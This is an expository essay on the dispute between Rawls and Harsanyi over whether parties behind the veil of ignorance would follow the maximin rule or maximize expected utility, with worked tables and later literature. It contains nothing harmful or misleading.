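# Maximin or expected utility: the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi

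## The original position and two rules for choosing in it

The original position is an imagined situation in which people agree on principles of justice for their society without knowing their own place in it. Someone who does not know whether she will be rich or poor, or whether her religion will be dominant or despised, cannot bend the principles in her own favour. John Rawls, a philosopher at Harvard, and John Harsanyi, an economist at Berkeley, both built a theory of justice on this idea, though Harsanyi did not use the name. Rawls thought that people in this situation would guard against the worst that could happen to them, and would choose principles that protect equal liberties and the position of the least advantaged. Harsanyi thought that they would maximize their expected utility, and would choose the form of utilitarianism that ranks institutions by the average utility of society's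 members. Because the two theories start from so much in common, the dispute is largely about how a sensible person should choose when she knows next to nothing about her prospects and nearly everything depends on the decision.

Harsanyi published first, with *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Rawls gave a short version of his own theory at a symposium in 1957 and published the full article, *Justice as Fairness*, in 1958. In a footnote to his main book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls credits Harsanyi's 1953 paper with the closest earlier statement of the idea that he knew. Harsanyi wrote a critique of the book, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, in May 1973, but it did not appear until June 1975. Rawls had published *Some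 Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* in May 1974, so Harsanyi's paper included a postscript replying to it. Rawls restated the whole argument in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), usually called the *Restatement*.

### What the parties know and what they want

Rawls calls the people in the original position "the parties" and the limit on their knowledge "the veil of ignorance". In section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says that they do not know their class, their talents, their idea of a good life, the generation they belong to, or how rich or civilized their society is. They also do not know their own psychology, including how much they dislike risk, so none of them can favour a principle because they like or dislike gambling. They do have general knowledge of economics, human psychology and how societies work.

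Because the parties do not know their own aims, Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods (section 25). These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which he assumes people want whatever their aims. Each party tries to get as many primary goods as she can for herself. She feels no envy, so she would not give up anything merely to see others have less.

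Behind the veil nothing distinguishes one party from another, so an argument that convinces one will convince them all, and they have nothing to bargain over. Rawls concludes (p. 139) that we can view the choice from the standpoint of one person selected at random. This simplification matters to the dispute with Harsanyi because it turns a contract among many people into something very like a single person's decision under ignorance, and economists already had theories about such decisions.

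The parties choose from a list of traditional conceptions of justice, to which Rawls adds his own two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives these principles in their mature form. The first secures equal basic liberties for everyone, including freedom of conscience, freedom of association and the political liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity. It also includes the difference principle, which requires society to arrange inequalities of income, wealth and power so that they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

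The two principles also come in a fixed order. Once a society can make the basic liberties effective, it may not trade any of them for economic gain, however large. Rawls calls this the priority of liberty. In section 26 he allows an exception only where conditions do not yet permit the full liberties, and only so far as restricting them prepares the way for a free society.

### Two rules of choice

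A chooser who follows the maximin rule ranks options by their worst outcomes, regardless of how likely those outcomes are, and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the least.

Rawls had already illustrated this attitude in 1958 with a person designing a practice in which his enemy will assign him his place. He used the image again in 1971, but warned that the parties lack information and do not actually believe in such an enemy, and that they should not reason from false premises. He also says, on page 153, that the maximin rule is not in general a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty. He needs it to be reasonable only in one unusual situation.

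The maximin rule is a way for a person to choose among options, while the difference principle is a standard for distributing goods in a society. One could accept either without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both focus on the worst position. Rawls probably added to the confusion in 1974 by calling the difference principle the maximin equity criterion, though he insisted in the same paper that it and the rule of choice are "two very different things".

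The rival rule is to maximize expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An option with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 2 has an expected utility of 6. The utility numbers represent a person's preferences. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out the standard theory, which holds that if someone's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy four axioms, numbers can be assigned to the final outcomes so that ranking the prospects by expected utility matches those preferences exactly.

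Decision theorists distinguish risk, where there is evidence for the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where there is little or no such evidence. The original position is a case of uncertainty. According to Harsanyi, most theorists from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s favoured the maximin rule or some relative of it for such cases. As paradoxes accumulated, the Bayesian school became dominant. It recommends maximizing expected utility even under uncertainty, using the chooser's own degrees of belief in place of the missing evidence. On Harsanyi's account, Rawls therefore adopted a rule that specialists had already abandoned.

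### From equal chances to average utility

Harsanyi's own model distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones. If a man prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist now and would be a minor official at best under socialism, his preference is personal. According to Harsanyi, it would be moral if he chose between the two systems as though he did not know his position in either and had the same chance of being each of the society's *n* members, from the best-off to the worst-off. The supposition of equal chances is the equiprobability assumption. Harsanyi adds that the man maximizes his expected utility.

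Average utility follows in one line. Let *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ be the utilities of the *n* members under some system. The chooser has a chance of 1/*n* of ending up with each of them, so his expected utility is

(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*,

and the right-hand side is just the average utility of the society. Whoever maximizes the one maximizes the other. Suppose that three people would have utilities of 2, 9 and 10 under one system, and of 5, 6 and 7 under another. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first, with an average of 7 against 6. A chooser who follows the maximin rule takes the second, because 5 is better than 2.

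The 1953 paper sketches the derivation in a few lines, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) remark in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. The derivation requires utilities that are comparable between persons. The chooser has to imagine living in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes, and to place the resulting utility on the same scale as everyone else's. Harsanyi thinks we do this all the time, whenever we decide which of two friends needs our help more.

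Rawls accepts the arithmetic and goes through it in section 27, imagining a newcomer who must decide which of several societies to join. At first the newcomer knows his own abilities and can estimate his prospects in each. Rawls then removes this knowledge step by step, until the newcomer has only the assumption that he is equally likely to be anyone. His prospect in each society then equals its average utility. Rawls thinks this is the best argument for preferring average to total utility. The two rank institutions alike when the population size is fixed. If the population can grow, total utility may favour a huge population at a very low level of well-being. The parties would have no reason to want that, because they care about their own lot and not about the sum.

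Rawls and Harsanyi differ over what the chooser knows. An earlier version of the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin". Behind the thin veil, the chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person he is, and he assumes a 1/*n* chance of being each of the *n* people. Behind the thick veil, the parties have no such probabilities. They also do not know what their society is like or what its members want, so they would have no utilities to multiply by 1/*n* even if they were given that figure.

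Rawls has a moral reason for making the veil so thick. The principles are meant for judging existing institutions, and those institutions shape what people want. The encyclopedia's example is a segregated society in which many people have acquired racist preferences. An impartial chooser who counts all preferences equally will count those too, so he will lean towards the arrangements that produced them.

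### A table on which the rules can part

Rawls illustrates the maximin rule with a small table in section 26. A person must choose one of three decisions, *d*₁, *d*₂ or *d*₃, without knowing which of three circumstances holds. Nobody is playing against him, and his choice has no effect on the circumstances. The table's entries are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ |
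|---|---|---|---|
| *d*₁ | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| *d*₂ | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| *d*₃ | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst outcomes are a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500, so the maximin rule, which does not require probabilities, selects *d*₃.

Now suppose the chooser gives each circumstance the same chance and maximizes expected money. The third decision has an expectation of 19/3, or about $633, and the other two have 13/3 each, or about $433. Both rules therefore select *d*₃ from the table as it stands, at least for someone who regards the circumstances as equally likely.

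The two rules can disagree under other probabilities. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ have a chance of 0.1 each and *c*₃ has a chance of 0.8, the expectations are 9.7 for *d*₁, 11.1 for *d*₂ and 7.5 for *d*₃. Maximising expected money now means choosing *d*₂, the decision with the largest possible loss, while the maximin rule still selects *d*₃. Less lopsided odds can produce the same disagreement. If *c*₂ and *c*₃ are equally likely, *d*₂ has a higher expectation than *d*₃ whenever the chance of *c*₁ is below 7/33, or about 21 per cent.

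These gains and losses are in money, and the option with the highest expected gain in money may not have the highest expected utility. Suppose a man owns $900 and his utility is the natural logarithm of his wealth in hundreds of dollars, so that each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. A loss of $800 would leave him with $100. At chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, his expected utility is about 2.80 for *d*₃ and about 2.79 for each of the others. He therefore chooses *d*₃, although *d*₂ offers him more money on average. A person who maximizes expected utility can be quite cautious about money, so showing that a gamble with a good monetary expectation would be rash does not refute him.

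Rawls is aware of the difference and says he uses monetary entries deliberately. The parties do not know their conception of the good, so they cannot estimate their utility in the ordinary sense. He also does not want the choice to depend on the preferences that people happen to have under given conditions. The parties therefore compare outcomes in terms of primary goods, which money represents in the table. They know much less than the illustration suggests, since they could not list the possible circumstances, let alone fill in the numbers. For this reason he speaks only of an *analogy* between the choice of his principles and the maximin rule.

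### Rawls's argument in four steps

The argument of 1971 runs over many pages and is not always easy to pin down. In section 28 of the *Restatement* Rawls puts it in four steps:

1. If there are conditions in which it is rational to follow the maximin rule when agreeing on principles for society's basic institutions, then under those conditions the parties would agree to the two principles rather than to the principle of average utility.
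2. There are such conditions, three in particular.
3. These three conditions hold in the original position.
4. Therefore the parties would agree to the two principles rather than to the principle of average utility.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the first three steps. Rawls grants that each is open to dispute and thinks the claim about the original position needs the most explaining. The conclusion is only that the two principles, taken together, rank above unrestricted average utility. Rawls makes a separate comparison with restricted utility, a mixed view that keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees a social minimum, and otherwise maximizes average utility.

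He takes the three conditions from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965).

- **No reliable probabilities.** The parties have no reliable basis for estimating how likely the various social circumstances are. A rule that ignores probabilities makes most sense where there are none worth using.
- **A satisfactory guaranteeable level.** The guaranteeable level is the best of the worst outcomes on offer, which a chooser secures by following the maximin rule. It must be good enough that she has little reason to care about getting more. In the table it is the gain of $500.
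- **Intolerable alternatives.** The worst outcomes of the other options lie far below the guaranteeable level, and are such that one can hardly accept them. In the table this would be so if losing $700 or $800 meant ruin.

In the original position, the guaranteeable level is the situation of the least advantaged in a society that fully realizes the two principles. The intolerable outcome is a society in which, under the principle of utility, some people have lost basic rights for the greater benefit of the rest. Rawls holds that the veil leaves the parties with only the vaguest knowledge of probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's derivation requires the chooser to assign a probability to being each person.

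## May the parties rely on probabilities?

Harsanyi's chooser uses the principle of insufficient reason to set his chance of being each member of society at 1/*n*. The principle treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no evidence about them. Rawls illustrates it in section 28 of *A Theory of Justice* with an example from Laplace. Someone is about to draw a ball from one of two urns with different ratios of black to red balls, but doesn't know which urn it is. Laplace would have him start by giving each urn an equal probability and revise as evidence comes in. Rawls grants that this lets people handle guesses and evidence within one theory, but he denies that the parties should base their choice of principles of justice on the principle of insufficient reason.

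### Why Rawls sets probabilities aside

Rawls's main reason for denying that the parties may rely on probabilities is that they lack evidence behind the veil. He assumes that a probability can guide a rational decision only if it has "an objective basis" (p. 172). That basis could be statistics or any other particular facts that help to compare the tendencies at work, but the parties have no such facts.

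He also considers whether general facts about society could supply equal chances, and adapts an argument by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If a government makes very many decisions that each maximize utility, a person who loses by some will gain by others and may expect to come out ahead. Rawls replies that this works only if the decisions are small and roughly independent, and if people move among social positions at random or the benefits rotate in some other way. Real societies don't meet these conditions. For example, abolishing tariffs on imported food may permanently change the relative positions of a country's landed and industrial classes, and the losers cannot count on a later law to compensate them.

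Rawls's other ground concerns the parties' descendants, who will have to live under the principles. He thinks we are more reluctant to take great risks for them than for ourselves (p. 169). We would do so only if we could not avoid the uncertainty, or if objective information indicated gains so large that refusing them would look irresponsible. The parties can largely avoid the uncertainty by choosing the two principles.

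Rawls changed his mind about how controversial the demand for evidence is. In 1971 he wrote that Bayesians and their opponents did not seem to dispute it, and disagreed only about how to use hunches and common sense. In section 29 of the *Restatement* he stipulates that probabilities must rest on at least some established facts or well-supported beliefs, and he concedes that this does not fit a general subjectivist, or Bayesian, view. The concession was necessary because Harsanyi holds such a view, and it means that the first condition depends on a stipulation he has no reason to accept.

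### The argument from bets

In section 6 of his 1975 paper, Harsanyi argues that a rational person cannot help using subjective probabilities, at least implicitly. He relies on a theorem of Bayesian decision theory that anyone whose choices satisfy a few postulates of rationality acts as if she were maximizing expected utility given some set of probabilities. The two postulates he quotes are that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and that a given chance of a more valuable prize is better than the same chance of a less valuable one. He says the others are more technical but equally compelling.

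Harsanyi's example is a pair of free bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if he loses. It would be irrational to refuse both. According to Harsanyi, someone who takes the first bet shows that she gives X at least an even chance of winning, and someone who takes the second shows that she gives him at most an even chance. He says that a person who follows the maximin rule also commits herself to a probability, because she acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one. In the original position, she would be acting as though she were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, which Harsanyi thinks cannot be justified.

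The inference is sound for a choice between the two bets but fails once there is a third option. The following test, which is not from Harsanyi or Rawls, adds a sure prize with a utility of 10. $100 has a utility of 100, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The chooser therefore regards the sure prize as exactly as good as a known 10 per cent chance of $100.

| | X wins | X loses |
|---|---|---|
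| Bet on X | 100 | 0 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 100 |
| Sure prize | 10 | 10 |

Each bet could leave her with 0, so the maximin rule selects the sure prize. Suppose she assigns a probability *p* to X's winning. The bet on X then has an expected utility of 100*p*, and the bet against him has 100(1 − *p*). If she is maximizing expected utility and prefers the sure prize to both bets, both figures must be below 10. But they add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more, and no value of *p* explains her choice. She would have to think X almost certain to lose when she considers the bet on him and almost certain to win when she considers the bet against him.

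The maximin chooser therefore does not rely on a hidden probability here. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, helps explain why by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Laplace's principle is a rule for forming beliefs, which the chooser then uses to calculate expected utility. The maximin rule, which Peres credits to Abraham Wald, is a rule for selecting actions and does not affect beliefs. Nehring (2016) warns more generally that formal inference alone cannot take us from facts about behaviour to conclusions about anything else.

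She does break one of the postulates, which decision theorists call independence, though Harsanyi does not quote it. Independence implies that if she prefers the sure prize to each bet, she must also prefer it to tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take. But the coin gives her an even chance of $100 whoever wins the election, which is worth 50 on her own scale. She could therefore do much better than the sure prize by tossing a coin, and this is a fair criticism of the maximin chooser. However, it shows that she breaks an axiom, not that she holds an absurd belief about X.

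The strict maximin rule also conflicts with the postulate about prizes. It ranks a bet that pays $100 if X wins no higher than one that pays $50 if X wins, because either bet could pay nothing. Comparing the next-worst outcomes whenever the worst ones are equal would fix this, but the rule would still violate independence.

Harsanyi's charge fits one description of the original position. He numbers the places in a society from best-off to worst-off, so the last place is the worst in every society. A person who was certain of getting it would choose exactly as the maximin rule directs. But the parties might instead be unsure which of two religions they will hold, and have to choose between establishing one, establishing the other, and giving both equal liberty. The religion that is worst to hold under one establishment is the best to hold under the other, so the choice has the same form as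 the table. If belonging to the established religion is worth 100 and belonging to the suppressed one is worth 0, no single probability explains a preference for equal liberty over both establishments unless equal liberty is worth more than 50.

### Must a rational person accept the postulates?

Many people violate the postulates when they know little about the probabilities. The best-known evidence is a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the version that Peres quotes, urn A contains 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and urn B contains 100 red and white balls in an unknown proportion. When red wins $10, many people choose to draw from A. When white wins $10, many of them choose A again. Someone who maximizes expected utility could make the first choice only if she thought B probably had more than 49 white balls, and the second only if she thought it probably had fewer than 49.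 People often remain attracted to both choices even after they notice the conflict.

That does not make the choices rational. Peres also mentions experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve in which subjects' aversion to unknown odds weakened once they were assured that a random process, free of human interference, would settle the outcome. Some of the aversion may therefore be a fear of being cheated. The parties have no reason to share this fear, because in Rawls's account they face no opponent.

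Leonard Savage's limits on his own theory help Rawls more. Harsanyi cites Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) as a source for the Bayesian case, but according to Peres, Savage confined the theory almost entirely to what he called "small worlds", decision problems with clear boundaries and measurable subjective probabilities. Parties who cannot list the possible circumstances do not face a problem of this kind.

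In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of choice in which the chooser holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Its axioms keep transitivity but weaken independence. The chooser calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, and takes the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If she thinks that urn B has between 40 and 60 red balls, she treats a draw from B as a 40 per cent chance of winning, whichever colour wins, so she prefers A both times.

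If her set contains every possible probability, the lowest expected utility of an option is the utility of its worst outcome, and the rule becomes the maximin rule. Rawls could therefore adopt this theory as a foundation, but he would have to assume extreme ignorance, not just uncertainty about the exact odds. In the election case, the chooser takes the sure prize over both bets only if her set includes probabilities below 0.1 and above 0.9 for X's winning.

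### More than two rules

Harsanyi writes that the only alternative to subjective probabilities is a rule from the maximin family, and that all such rules lead to highly irrational decisions. But his everyday examples all concern the strict maximin rule, and the family includes others. Peres discusses two of these, and both can be applied to Rawls's table of gains and losses from section 26.

Leonid Hurwicz's criterion ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. On Rawls's table it selects *d*₃, as the maximin rule does, unless the best outcome gets a weight of more than 13/19, or about 0.68. A more optimistic chooser takes *d*₂. Savage's minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available in the circumstances is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 12 for *d*₁, 13 for *d*₂ and 6 for *d*₃, so it also selects *d*₃. Adding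 an option can reverse this rule's ranking of the others. Savage accepted this weakness. He thought it would not be strange if a banquet committee about to order chicken learned that goose was available and compromised on duck.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory also allows positions between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Suppose that a party takes equal chances as her best guess but does not fully trust it. Her set contains every mixture that gives a weight of 1 − *ε* to equal chances and a weight of *ε* to some other distribution, whatever it may be. The lowest expected utility of a society is then

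(1 − *ε*) × (average utility) + *ε* × (utility of the worst-off).

This is Harsanyi's principle when *ε* is 0 and the maximin rule when *ε* is 1. In the earlier example, the society with utilities of 2, 9 and 10 scores 7 − 5*ε* and the one with utilities of 5, 6 and 7 scores 6 − *ε*, so the party prefers the second when *ε* is greater than one quarter.

Others defend positions between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but gives extra weight to the interests of the relatively worse off. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that if the parties dislike unknown odds, as Ellsberg's subjects do, they will favour a form of egalitarianism that differs from the views of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak. So the absence of reliable probabilities does not by itself lead to the maximin rule,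 and Rawls also needs his other two conditions.

### What the equal chances leave open

To compare principles, a party needs both the probability of being each person in a given society and the probability that her society will be of a given kind. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a society of kind *s*, and *ū*(*s*) is the average utility that a principle would produce there, then the expected utility of choosing the principle is the sum of *p*(*s*)*ū*(*s*) over all the kinds. Harsanyi's 1/*n* chance of being each person yields the averages but not *p*(*s*).

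Rawls's argument in the *Restatement* is mostly about this missing probability. The parties know that conditions in their society are favourable enough for a constitutional democracy, but they do not know whether its people have the political will for one. Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the economic means and an educated population but lacked the will. History contains more aristocracies, theocracies, dictatorships and class-states than democracies, but Rawls doubts that anyone could say whether this record makes those regimes more likely than democracy.

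The principle of insufficient reason is of little use here, because the probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides the possibilities. Democracy gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "democracy" and "anything else", but one fifth if they are the five kinds just named. Harsanyi's assumption applies to a natural list, since people can be counted, but there is no such list of kinds of society.

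Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, raises a similar objection to Buchak. Her chooser needs to know how many people would be in each social class under every principle on offer. To predict this for average utility, the chooser would have to know what wages would fill the necessary jobs, and so how a great many people weigh income against leisure. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know this in advance, though he says he cannot prove it. Buchak (2023) had already replied by considering what would follow if it could be known. In her view, if a law of human behaviour meant that a certain arrangement always put 60 per cent of people in the upper class, knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour herself, so there is no reason to hide it from the parties.

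Weithman answers that the veil has another purpose besides impartiality. Class sizes would depend on a society's technology, culture and markets, some of which may be unjust. If the parties chose their principles in light of these features, people could not use the principles to criticize the features. This is a good reason for a thick veil when the subject is a society's basic institutions, though Weithman allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. But the reason is a moral one, based on what the principles are for, and it does not refute a Bayesian, who can assign subjective probabilities to class sizes as readily as to anything else.

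Kurtulmus argues in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the parties would face a choice under uncertainty even if they knew for certain that their chances were equal. Expected-utility theory assumes that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can always be outweighed. Kurtulmus thinks that this assumption fails for some of the outcomes the parties face, and that our language for comparing outcomes is too vague for anyone to know exactly where it begins to fail.

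### Equal chances as a moral premise

Harsanyi has another defence of 1/*n*, which does not depend on evidence. In a footnote, he says the equiprobability assumption can also express the purely moral principle that basic moral judgments must give the same weight in advance to the interests of every member of society.

On this reading, the assumption is a moral premise that gives people equal weight, so it is hard to criticize as a probability. But it then gives Harsanyi's argument less support. The equal weights no longer come from a self-interested person's choice, and average utility follows because Harsanyi has decided to add up everyone's interests with equal weights. A follower of the maximin rule can also claim to treat people equally, since it makes no difference to her who the worst-off person is. Weithman cites a 2001 argument by Philippe Mongin that in effect shows that equal treatment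 does not require equal probabilities.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, interprets the whole disagreement this way and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a technical quarrel about applying decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal ones to represent impersonality, a point of view that belongs to nobody in particular. On this reading, whether to admit probabilities depends on which ideal one can defend, not on a theorem.

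Rawls's text supports Moehler on this point. Rawls says he assumes that the parties discount probabilities based on the principle of insufficient reason "to fill out the description of the original position" (p. 173), so he is specifying a model. Decision theory still matters on Moehler's reading, because someone has to show why parties without probabilities should follow the maximin rule rather than Hurwicz's criterion or minimax regret.

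### Who could complain?

Harsanyi thinks that the appeal to descendants favours his side. If the original position had been a real event, and someone's ancestor had voted for institutions that gave undue priority to the worst-off person, everyone else would have a legitimate complaint. The vote might have denied a patient a life-saving drug or a gifted student a higher education. The ancestor could justify assuming equal chances by the principle of insufficient reason or by equal moral weight, but he could not justify acting as though he were certain to be the worst-off.

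The reversal shows that Rawls cannot consider only one set of descendants. It does not show that the better-off have the stronger complaint, because anyone who uses the word "undue" has already assumed that the worst-off got too much. Rawls imagines a descendant who has lost basic liberties, and Harsanyi one who has missed a large benefit. Which descendant has the stronger complaint depends on how bad their positions are, and we cannot determine that from probabilities.

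Buchak and Peres offer independent support for caution on behalf of others. Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Peres points to accountants, who traditionally enter an asset of uncertain value at its lowest estimate. But neither example requires anyone to ignore a probability for which there is good evidence. Peres also restricts his defence of the maximin rule to cooperation among people now living, so it does not support using the rule on behalf of descendants.

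By the time of the *Restatement*, Rawls gave the first condition only "a relatively minor role" and wanted to avoid difficult points in the theory of probability. He argues that the condition need hold only in part, provided that the guaranteeable level is satisfactory and the other options could turn out intolerably. But he cannot drop it altogether, because if the parties had solid evidence that average utility would deprive someone of her liberty in only one society in a billion, insuring against that loss would seem much less urgent. How much evidence they would need to change their minds depends on how much they stand to lose and how little they would gain by taking the risk.

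## How much should the worst outcome count?

Rawls thinks the maximin rule is reasonable when the minimum it guarantees is satisfactory and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. Harsanyi thinks it is reasonable only when it leads to much the same choice as maximizing expected utility.

### The job in Chicago

In section 2 of his 1975 paper, Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so under the maximin rule she should stay, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

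Suppose a woman must choose between a poor job and an excellent one that she would have to fly to. Death has a utility of 0 for her, the poor job 0.99 and the excellent job 1. If she maximizes expected utility, she will fly whenever the chance of a fatal crash is below 1 in 100. If she follows the maximin rule, she will refuse to fly however small that chance is. Harsanyi argues that the rule therefore violates continuity, which requires that if she prefers the excellent job to the poor one, and the poor one to death, she should accept some small enough chance of death to get the excellent job.

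Rawls had already raised a similar difficulty himself. On page 157 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers a sequence of tables, one for each natural number *n*:

| | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | *n* |
| Second row | 1/*n* | 1 |

The maximin rule selects the second row for every *n*, because 1/*n* is more than 0. When *n* is a million, the chooser gives up 999,999 in one circumstance to gain a millionth in the other. If the circumstances are equally likely, the expected values of the first and second rows are *n*/2 and (1 + 1/*n*)/2, so the first is higher from *n* = 2 onwards. Rawls does not assume equal chances, but he agrees that at some point in the sequence it becomes irrational to follow the rule.

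Harsanyi's Chicago example refutes maximin as a general rule, but one of Rawls's answers is that he never proposed it as one. In a note to section 28 of the *Restatement*, he says that proposing it would be irrational for the reasons Harsanyi gives, and that on this point "there was, and is, no disagreement". The example also fails two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. Accident records show how likely a crash is, and the job she can be sure of is tedious and badly paid, so she has good reason to want more.

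Rawls also answers that such extreme choices do not arise among feasible institutions. He argues that where equal liberty and open positions are in force, raising the prospects of the better-off also raises those of the worst-off, at least up to a point. This claim about how economies work may be true. But a rule that is absurd when *n* is a million must start to go wrong at some smaller value, and the claim does not establish where. Rawls needs his second and third conditions to show that the choice between the two principles and average utility falls within the range where the rule is still reasonable.

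The flight to Chicago is still awkward for Rawls, because someone who dies in a crash loses everything that the basic liberties protect. If a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for a better job, he has to explain why no chance of losing one's religious liberty is worth accepting for anything. His answer in section 30 of the *Restatement* is that people regard their religious and moral convictions as non-negotiable. If his opponent insists that there is always some rate of exchange between any two interests, he says, they have reached an apparent impasse. He also describes the parties as trustees, who may not gamble with other people's liberties. But parents also act on behalf of others, and they accept a small risk of death for their children when they put them on planes. Rawls has a stronger argument when he says that the parties, unlike the passenger, have no evidence that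 the danger is small.

### Outcomes that people could not accept

The third condition requires that the principle of average utility could really lead to an intolerable outcome. In 1971 Rawls mentioned the old charge that the principle might justify slavery, or at least serious violations of liberty, but did not try to prove it. The *Restatement* relies on a milder case, in which a large majority benefits from limiting the political liberties or religious freedom of a small, weak minority.

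Rawls sets out the standard utilitarian reply on page 159 of *A Theory of Justice*. Utilitarians assume that people have similar utility functions and that each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. A fixed amount of income then yields the most utility when it is divided equally, and they treat rights and liberties in much the same way. Rawls does not object to this reasoning if the assumptions are sound. But he thinks they may be only probably true, and that the parties would rather write the liberties into their principles than let them depend on a calculation.

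Harsanyi later added another safeguard by refusing to count antisocial preferences, such as malice, envy and the pleasures of cruelty. Rawls replies that classical utilitarianism counts every satisfaction, whatever its source, and that Harsanyi needs to explain why some should count for nothing. He suspects that Harsanyi is relying on a theory of basic rights. The safeguard is also incomplete, since a majority that bears a minority no ill will could still gain cheap labour or a quieter public life by restricting it.

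In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) models how people would respond to economic incentives under utilitarianism and under Rawls's two principles. He finds that when people differ enough in productive ability, utilitarianism gives everyone higher well-being. This can happen because the difference principle maximizes the primary goods of the least advantaged, not their well-being. Where the result holds, the parties could choose utilitarianism without using probabilities or taking any view about risk. But it holds only in certain circumstances, and the third condition concerns whether utilitarianism could turn out intolerably in others.

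Rawls also argues from what he calls the strains of commitment. In section 29 of *A Theory of Justice*, he points out that the parties are making a final agreement, which they must be able to keep even if the worst happens. Someone who gambled on average utility and lost would have to accept lower prospects for her whole life so that others could have more, knowing that she could have had the two principles instead. Rawls doubts that anyone could promise in good faith to accept this.

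The *Restatement* makes the reasoning more exact by arguing that people can rationally choose more things than they can agree to. Someone who only chooses can take a chance and still intend to recover what she can if it goes badly, but someone who has agreed to a principle of justice must willingly apply it for the rest of her life. She cannot object that the original position was unfair to her or that the result was a surprise, since the parties knew it was possible.

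Rawls presents the argument from the strains of commitment as part of the case for maximin from the third condition. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, holds that it works independently of the rational-choice argument for maximin, which he calls precarious. Waldron seems right, because the strains of commitment rule out some principles but do not determine how the parties should choose among the rest. A party who maximizes expected utility could accept that average utility is ruled out and then choose the remaining principle with the highest expected utility.

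The argument has its own weakness, because ordinary good faith tolerates small risks. People sign mortgages in good faith even though they might lose their jobs and be unable to pay. Rawls needs a stricter standard to exclude average utility because of a merely possible outcome, and he supplies one by requiring that the parties be able to honour the agreement in all relevant and foreseeable circumstances. The agreement's finality is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than a mortgage, but a utilitarian could still ask how likely a circumstance must be before it is relevant.

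### When the two rules agree

Harsanyi concedes that the maximin rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but claims that it does so only when the option it recommends has an expected utility as high, or almost as high, as the best available. To test this, we can compare two societies, each divided into two groups of equal size. The groups have incomes of 10 and 100 in the richer society, and 20 and 40 in the more equal one. The maximin rule selects the more equal society. If someone maximizes expected utility and has an even chance of being in either group, their choice depends on how quickly the utility of income levels off.

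The table below gives, for several utility functions, the certain income that this chooser would consider exactly as good as each society.

| Utility of an income *x* | Richer society (10, 100) | More equal society (20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 55 | 30 |
| ln *x* | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| −1/*x* | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| −1/*x*¹⁰ | 10.7 | 21.4 |

With linear or logarithmic utility, she prefers the richer society. With a utility of −1/*x*, she prefers the more equal one, because the difference between 10 and 20 now matters more than the difference between 40 and 100. As the curvature increases further, the figures approach 10 and 20, the lowest incomes in the two societies, so her choices get closer to those of the maximin rule.

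They never become quite the same, because she still considers probabilities. Suppose the poor group in the richer society shrinks while incomes stay the same. With a utility of −1/*x*, she switches to the richer society once its poor group falls below about 31 per cent of the population. A follower of the maximin rule would not switch even if only one person in a million were poor.

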